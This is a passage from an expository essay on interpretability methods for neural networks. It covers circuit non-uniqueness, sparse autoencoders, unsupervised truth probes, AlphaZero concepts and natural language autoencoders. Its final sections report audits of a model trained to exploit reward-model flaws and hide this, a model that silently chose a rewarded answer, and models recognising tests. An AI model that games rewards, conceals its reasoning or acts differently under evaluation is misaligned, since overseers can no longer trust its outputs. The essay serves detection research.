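Researchers who study networks can run these controls much more easily than epigraphers can, because they can make any number of random networks with exactly the same design as the trained one. Epigraphers cannot create another Bronze Age civilisation that had seals but no writing, and critics can object that the maker of an invented one like SIGIL knew the tests.

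The controls also differ in how much outside information they need. Someone who found the undocumented electronic-nose network could replace its weights with random numbers, run both versions on the same inputs and see whether training had changed the features. They could do this without knowing that the inputs had anything to do with gas. But to test what a feature stands for, they would need candidate explanations to compare, and those would have to come from outside the network.

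## Is there one right way to divide up a network?

Ventris had Emmett Bennett's reliable list of signs, while scholars of Rongorongo still have no agreed list. Researchers who study a neural network also need an inventory of its parts, and they often write as if there were only one, referring to "the circuit" for a task. If several inventories fit the evidence equally well, it isn't clear which parts researchers should interpret.

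### Many circuits for one logic gate

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The researchers trained it to compute XOR, a logic function that is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to build XOR out of simpler functions, such as "both inputs are 1". Explaining the network therefore requires identifying which functions it uses and which neurons compute them.

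They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they tested the possible subsets of neurons and connections by deleting everything else, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. A reading sets a cutoff for each neuron, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and the gates have to fit together from one layer to the next. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network, not counting readings that only swap the labels 0 and 1.

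In the other search, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry out its steps. They tested each match as the solvers of Casper's puzzle had, by swapping neurons' activations between inputs. If a neuron carries out a step such as "at least one input is 1", the output should match what the formula gives after the same swap. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs, and a perfect score requires agreement on all of them. Both formulas the researchers tried on this network passed, and there were 159 ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

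Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network, and two of them show how explanations can conflict. The cutoffs imply that two neurons in the first layer, P and Q, both have their highest activation when neither input is 1, a medium one when one input is 1, and their lowest when both are. A cutoff can therefore go either above or below the medium level.

| Inputs | Activation of P and Q | First explanation | Second explanation |
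|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High | P = 1, Q = 1 | P = 1, Q = 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Medium | P = 1, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Low | P = 0, Q = 0 | P = 0, Q = 0 |

In the first explanation, P computes "not both" and Q computes "neither", and the second swaps these functions. Either way, a neuron in the next layer is 1 when P and Q match, and the output neuron reverses this to give XOR. Both explanations fit all the activations, but they give P different functions.

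An obvious compromise is that P and Q both count how many inputs are 1. The conflict arises only because the method allows each neuron two values, but these neurons have three. Many of the 45,500 explanations may be artefacts of this kind. But that doesn't explain how 85 different sets of neurons and connections could each compute XOR without the rest of the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody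 can run this kind of search on a language model, so we don't know whether the problem is as bad there.

### Can several explanations be acceptable?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists already accept this in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but predict the same motion. Quine similarly judged translations by whether conversation went smoothly.

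The reply works well for XOR, because both explanations of P and Q are right about all four possible inputs. But a language model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. Two explanations that agree on every tested prompt might disagree on an untested one, and then it matters which is correct.

The purpose of the explanation also matters. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model to check claims such as "a model will never lie", and one useful explanation among many isn't enough for that. Someone who found one of the 85 XOR circuits and switched off a connection in it might find that the network still computed XOR by another route.

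Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers report all the explanations that fit their evidence equally well. Ventris's grid in effect did this for the sounds of Linear B. Simplicity is of limited help in choosing among such explanations. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

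### When a dictionary has only one answer

Sparse autoencoders avoid logic gates and cutoffs, but more than one dictionary of features may fit the same activations. Statisticians call finding such a dictionary "dictionary learning" and have worked out conditions under which it has one answer. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) defines an answer as "essentially unique" if every other answer comes from reordering and rescaling the same features.

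The same activation can sometimes be split into features in more than one way. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If two features can be active at once, the activation (1, 1) might be the first two together or the third alone. If only one can be active at a time, it must be the third.

The general rule depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. In this example the spark is 3. If at most *k* features are active at once, and *k* is less than half the spark, no activation has two readings. If two different weighted sums of at most *k* features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2*k* features that cancel out. That is impossible because 2*k* is less than the spark.

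This rule assumes that the dictionary is already known. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that activations can also determine the dictionary, if they include the right examples. For *m* features, the proof uses

*N* = *k* × C(*m*, *k*)²

examples, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *m*. With 16 features and three active at once, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800. With 16,384 features and 64 active, a typical size for a sparse autoencoder, it is about 10³⁶³. Far fewer examples are enough under stronger assumptions about how the features occur, so the second figure doesn't make the task hopeless. It does mean that this particular proof is no guarantee for a real sparse autoencoder.

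Features that point in nearly the same direction cause a more practical problem. Suppose a network has one feature for mathematics and another for physics, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the spark condition may still hold. But the distance between them is only √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. If an autoencoder's reconstructions are usually off by more than that, it can use one feature in place of the other with little penalty.

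A stricter condition, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. If *z* is a list of feature strengths and *Dz* is the activation those features add up to, the condition is

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every list with few enough active features, where δ is a small number and ‖…‖ means length. Suppose mathematics has strength 1 and physics has strength −1. Then ‖*z*‖² is 2, but the two features nearly cancel and ‖*Dz*‖² is only 0.02. The condition holds only if δ is at least 0.99, which is hardly a restriction at all.

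### Changing only the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the activations determined the features, and training reliably found them, a different seed would give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds.

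Each feature in an autoencoder has two vectors, one that detects it and one that adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of the two autoencoders to make the detecting vectors as similar as possible overall, then paired them again using the other vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

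By this standard, 42% of features recurred for Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a dictionary of about 33,000 features, but only 30% recurred for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had appeared in no other run. Some of these looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. A single run therefore misses features researchers would want to know about, and Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the result as a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

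Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. With suitable settings, they got an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features from different runs on a language model. This is closer to the earlier result than it sounds, because an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features recur. The average would be about 0.80 if 60% of features had close matches at 0.97 and the other 40% had poor ones at 0.55.

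The features that don't recur may also be less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. A feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, but most features recurred in nearly every run or almost none. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Unstable features were also more often active on word fragments or punctuation.

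Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space. Each run seems to divide that region differently, as the two statisticians did with the exam results. An unstable feature may therefore describe something real that has no preferred division into parts, rather than noise.

More data helps, but scores for reconstruction and explanation can hide how much is needed, because they may give little sign that the features are still changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the large run, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Yet its reconstructions at 5 million tokens were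 already close to those of the large run, and its explanations didn't consistently improve with more data.

### Making the runs agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to fix the instability. Locatello had also led the 2019 work on disentanglement. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, any two training runs would give approximately the same dictionary and the same strengths for every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. The definition needs both conditions because, as they prove, two autoencoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well but still disagree about which features are active.

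They made three changes to a standard design that keeps only the *k* strongest features for each input. First, they allowed negative strengths, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for a direction and its opposite. Second, they added a training penalty for violating the restricted isometry property. There are too many combinations of features to check them all, so the penalty covers only features that compete to be active on the same input. Third, they replaced the one-step calculation of the strengths with one that revises them five times.

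Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it. "Dictionary" is the average similarity of matched features from different runs. "Active features" is the overlap between the sets of features that two runs use for the same input. The artificial data came from 4,096 known features in random directions.

| Version | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: active features | Pythia 160M: dictionary | Pythia 160M: active features |
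|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step calculation added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data the final version is nearly perfect. On Pythia it has the lowest reconstruction error of the four but also the worst agreement between runs. Most of the improvement comes from allowing negative strengths. Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement between runs to the training process, which may settle on different solutions from different starting points. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few fixed features, in which case there might be no single dictionary to find.

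Comparing runs can expose wrong features but, as with the keys to SIGIL, agreement doesn't prove that the features are right. Nelson and colleagues call agreement a "pre-requisite". For example, principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which data vary most, would divide the exam results into general ability and a leaning towards numbers on every run, even if the real causes were numerical and verbal ability.

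Sparse autoencoders can make repeatable mistakes too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a network has separate features for thunder and lightning, but every text in the sample mentions both or neither. Each run could find a single "storm" feature instead of the two, and the runs would agree even though they had all made the same error.

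### What interventions add

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. The first is whether two things vary together (association). The second is what happens on average if someone changes one of them (intervention). The third is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactual). Evidence that answers a question on one rung isn't enough to answer a question on the rung above.

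On this ladder, the features of a sparse autoencoder are evidence of association, and so are explanations that correctly predict when a feature is active. Switching off a circuit and observing a change in the output is evidence about an intervention, but other circuits might have the same effect.

Watching the activations may not be enough to choose between two accounts of a network. Suppose that two features have strengths *a* and *b*, which are equal on every available prompt. One researcher thinks the output is *a* + *b*, and another thinks it is 3*a* − *b*. Both formulas give 2*a* on every prompt, so more prompts of the same kind can't settle which is right. A single intervention can settle it. If someone raises *b* by 1 and leaves *a* alone, the output will rise by 1 under the first formula and fall by 1 under the second.

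In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by ranking them on how closely their activations correlate with it. Such a ranking can't determine the size of a planned intervention's effect, or even whether it will be positive or negative, unless the prompts happen to vary in the direction of the intervention.

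Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that one method ranked first barely changed this figure, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their wider tests on four models support the same conclusion.

In those tests, they used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, to predict the effect of removing a feature. When removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a probe. The probe did worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because it read only the last position in the prompt and so couldn't predict any effect from removing a feature that was active only earlier.

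Gradients are still internal evidence, but they reveal differences that activations alone do not. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

But interventions don't guarantee a unique answer. In the XOR network, all 159 assignments of steps to neurons had already passed a causal test. The choice of intervention also matters. Joshi and colleagues note that if every available intervention changes sentiment and topic together, even a method with a proof of uniqueness will recover a mixture of the two.

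### Networks with a known answer

The most direct way to test these methods is to use them on a network whose workings are known. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what every part does. Compiled weights don't look much like those of a trained network, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to follow the same steps as compiled ones, with each step in a known place.

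Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of these networks to check how researchers score circuits. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how well a circuit reproduces the network's output when signals from the rest of the network are replaced, such as with zeros, averages or signals from another prompt. For each known circuit, they made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of its parts for others. They then checked whether the circuit that more often gave the same answers as the full network on new prompts also had the higher score.

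| Replacement signals | Pairs of rival circuits that the score ranked wrongly, across the ten networks |
|---|---|
| From another prompt | 0.7–16.3% |
| Averages | 1.1–21.6% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% |

With zeros, the score also ranked a rival above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons on one network. In those cases, the rival matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit did, on average. A better search wouldn't help in those cases, because even if it found the known circuit, the score would still rank the rival higher.

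Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals are part of the problem, because they give the remaining parts inputs that those parts would never normally receive. When the researchers restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected mistakes disappeared. Their own measure of behaviour is also imperfect, because it too replaces outside signals, using signals from other prompts. The choice of score is only one source of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that which circuit researchers find also depends on how they divide the network into components and select connections.

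Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model whose features can be seen directly. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of certain layers to be active at a time. Each such layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, as a sparse autoencoder assumes. The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. A language model's explanations of them scored 0.866, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

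They then gave a sparse autoencoder the layer's outputs, the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. It reconstructed the outputs with an error of only about 4%, but it recovered the true vectors poorly. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest one it found was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. This is better than chance, as the closest of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24.

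The dictionary-learning theory suggests that the answer was probably unique. The vectors have 256 dimensions, so the spark could be as high as 257, and eight active features is far below half of that. Unless training had made some small group of vectors linearly dependent, the correct dictionary would determine which neurons were active. The autoencoder's poor result is therefore more likely due to the method than to a lack of information in the activations.

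A transcoder did better, with an average similarity of 0.709. It has much the same design as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so its training reflects what the layer computes as well as what comes out. Song and colleagues got a score of 0.97 on artificial data with just 16 features in 8 dimensions, using an autoencoder with the correct number of active features. A standard autoencoder scored 0.63.

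The good scores come from the simplest cases, where the data fit the method's assumptions almost exactly. Real language models are unlikely to fit them so well. When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Testing a method on these networks is like testing a decipherment program on Gothic before trying it on Iberian. If the method fails on the known case, there is good reason to distrust it, but success is reassuring only if the unknown case is similar enough.

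## What happens when no human label exists?

Researchers can check a method on a network where the answer is known, but for many of the things they most want to read in a large network, they have no known answer to compare with. For example, they may want to know whether a network's activations contain a more accurate answer than the one it gives, or which features of a chess position a superhuman program uses but grandmasters miss. People understand the inputs and outputs in both cases, but that may not help them interpret the layers in between.

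### Truth without labels

A language model can output a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer, partly because it learned to imitate human text, including its misconceptions. Researchers can train a probe on statements labelled true or false, but only for questions people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

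Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

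loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80% on the same model.

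CCS separates answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is the true one, because swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves the loss unchanged if they add up to 1. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever choice was more accurate, which requires labels. They point out that the word "and" could in principle identify the true group, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but false if either part is false.

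In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found a more serious problem. A probe could score the "Yes" version of a question 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, with the scores reversed for the "No" version, regardless of which answer is true.

| Question | Truth probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) | Animal probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) |
|---|---|---|
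| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair of outputs adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so both probes have a perfect loss of 0, and more questions wouldn't distinguish them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of the questions. They compare their result to the 2019 theorem on disentanglement, and their result has a similar loophole. A simple probe may be unable to compute most of these properties, and training might happen to favour truth.

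Their experiments suggest that training favours whatever is most prominent in the activations. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and ran CCS and two other unlabelled methods on Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about a new company, but the other two methods mostly did not.

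These prompts are contrived, and a model further trained to follow instructions showed as clear an effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. But probes trained with labels still worked, so the model had the information about the reviews and the unlabelled methods missed it. "Alice's opinion" is also a guess about what the unlabelled methods found, since they may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt.

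Burns had suggested that few features would behave like truth, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth. They expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have the same problem.

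Later researchers have had more success by training a model on easy questions with known answers, then asking it hard ones. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in English about another model's activations. The training questions included whether a review was positive and which words came just before. The researchers then tried these oracles on 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, they scored 59%, compared with 52%.

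The oracle had never trained on activations from these altered models, and the secret words weren't in the prompts, so it must have got them from the activations. But the researchers could count its successes only because they knew the secret words. The oracle's answers were wrong about four times in five, so someone who didn't know the word would need another way to tell which answers were right.

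### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can still find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that human players lack.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers one to the others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains this preference and that a direction *v* in the activations stands for it. At each step of the preferred line and a rejected one, the direction has to satisfy

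*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected),

where *z* is the list of activations for a position, and the product measures how strongly the concept is present. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the directions that fit, the method favours those with few non-zero numbers. The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.

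Two filters then removed most of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of the network, which at first rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrate the concept. This version trained on some of those positions and had to improve on others, with training on random positions as a control. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only new concepts, meaning those whose direction could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

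Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. The study reports percentages, which readers can convert to numbers of answers using the number of puzzles at each stage.

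| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All the grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but the smallest gain amounts to one puzzle. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a control for the network but report no comparable control for the grandmasters. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because they learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. One grandmaster didn't seem to learn a concept that involved valuing space over lost material, choosing AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in one after it.

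In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately, but the pawn's advance has left a weakness that later makes a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move "clever". Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, so the new part is probably combining it with the sacrifice.

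The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or definitions. They could do this because they knew the pieces, the legal moves and what counted as winning, which let them follow a line of play and see why AlphaZero preferred it. The same concepts would have been useless to them if they had seen only lists of activations from an unknown game.

The study therefore shows that people can sometimes learn a concept they lacked, provided they understand the setting. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn, because it kept only concepts that another network could learn from a small set of examples. Some of the discarded candidates were presumably meaningless, and others may have been too hard to teach.

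### Explanations in English

A language model deals with far more than chess, and nobody can write puzzles for everything in it. An activation oracle can answer questions about the model, but only if researchers know what to ask. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need questions. Their method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaces the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English.

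A natural language autoencoder contains two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

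This objective doesn't tie any word to its usual meaning. As in Putnam's shuffle, the error would be the same if the verbalizer wrote "Cairo" for every activation about London and the reconstructor treated "Cairo" as London. The description needn't be readable, and in some early runs it became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

The descriptions stay in English mainly because of how training begins. Both copies come from a model that already writes English, and they are first trained on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers asked Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" while reading a text, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". A penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from this starting point. The descriptions therefore still depend on the English these models learned from people and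 on one model's guesses about what another represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the words probably have roughly their usual meanings. But the descriptions often included false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text doesn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred from one word of the text to the next were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

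Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would have little effect on the reconstruction score. People can check the first part against the text, but checking the second requires an intervention or other independent evidence.

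This argument seems right, and it also limits what the Anthropic team's own checks can show. They found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but all of those claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* calls it only "implausible", not false, because nobody can rule out that the description is true of the underlying computation.

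A model that writes explanations may also rely on its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3, the better method answered 64% of the questions correctly from the activations. The same model also scored 64% from the original text alone, so a good score doesn't show that an explainer has learned anything from the activations beyond what the text says. Li and colleagues also found that when the explainer knew facts that the model it was explaining didn't, it often supplied them. The secret-word test is better in this respect, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training revealed the word.

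*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes explainers that developed blind spots for particular concepts after further training. Activations may therefore contain a concept even if an explainer's output omits it.

The best evidence for natural language autoencoders comes from an audit with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and to hide this. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could trace the model's odd behaviour to this knowledge without seeing its training data, but a sparse autoencoder didn't help them. The researchers had also kept the invented documents out of the autoencoder's training text, although the autoencoder began as a copy of the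 model that had learned from them.

This comes much closer than CCS did to recovering hidden knowledge without labels. But the knowledge came from English documents, so English words for it already existed. If an activation had no English equivalent, the verbalizer would still produce an English description. Some of the 20–40% of variation that the descriptions miss might have no English equivalent, though much of it could be detail that doesn't fit into a few sentences.

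The method also requires a network that can produce text, which neither AlphaZero nor the undocumented electronic-nose network can do. A researcher could train a separate language model to describe their activations, but would need some descriptions to start with. Chess players could supply these for AlphaZero, but whoever found the electronic-nose network would be unable to write any.

### Reasoning that stays in the activations

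Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit something that affected the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Researchers have therefore tried to read the unwritten steps from the models' activations.

Šekrst and Geld take their standard for such readings from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Lindsey's group asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected if the model was using the state to find the capital. The features came from a substitute network built to imitate the original, which is a weakness, but the original model gave the new answer.

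Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". This fits the idea that it had planned the rhyme, but the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely.

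Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the same model for an odd number but noted in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, odd numbers became much more common, although neither word names a number. So the activations at that point affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld add that these activations may represent the instructions and not a belief about them. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

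In a third case, the researchers gave the model a sum to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how features affect an answer, supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem.

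It is much harder to check whether a model recognises that a conversation is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real conversations, pushed the activations towards or away from recognising a test, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, as expected. On 10 of 16 tests, they mentioned it in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely tracks artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way.

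The false alarms give some support to this objection. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. More prompts may not resolve this, because the model's activations could directly track any feature of a prompt that would lead it to recognise a test. How the model uses the information would be better evidence. If the activations represent "this is a test", changing them should affect the model's behaviour wherever being tested would matter, even when the prompt looks nothing like a test.
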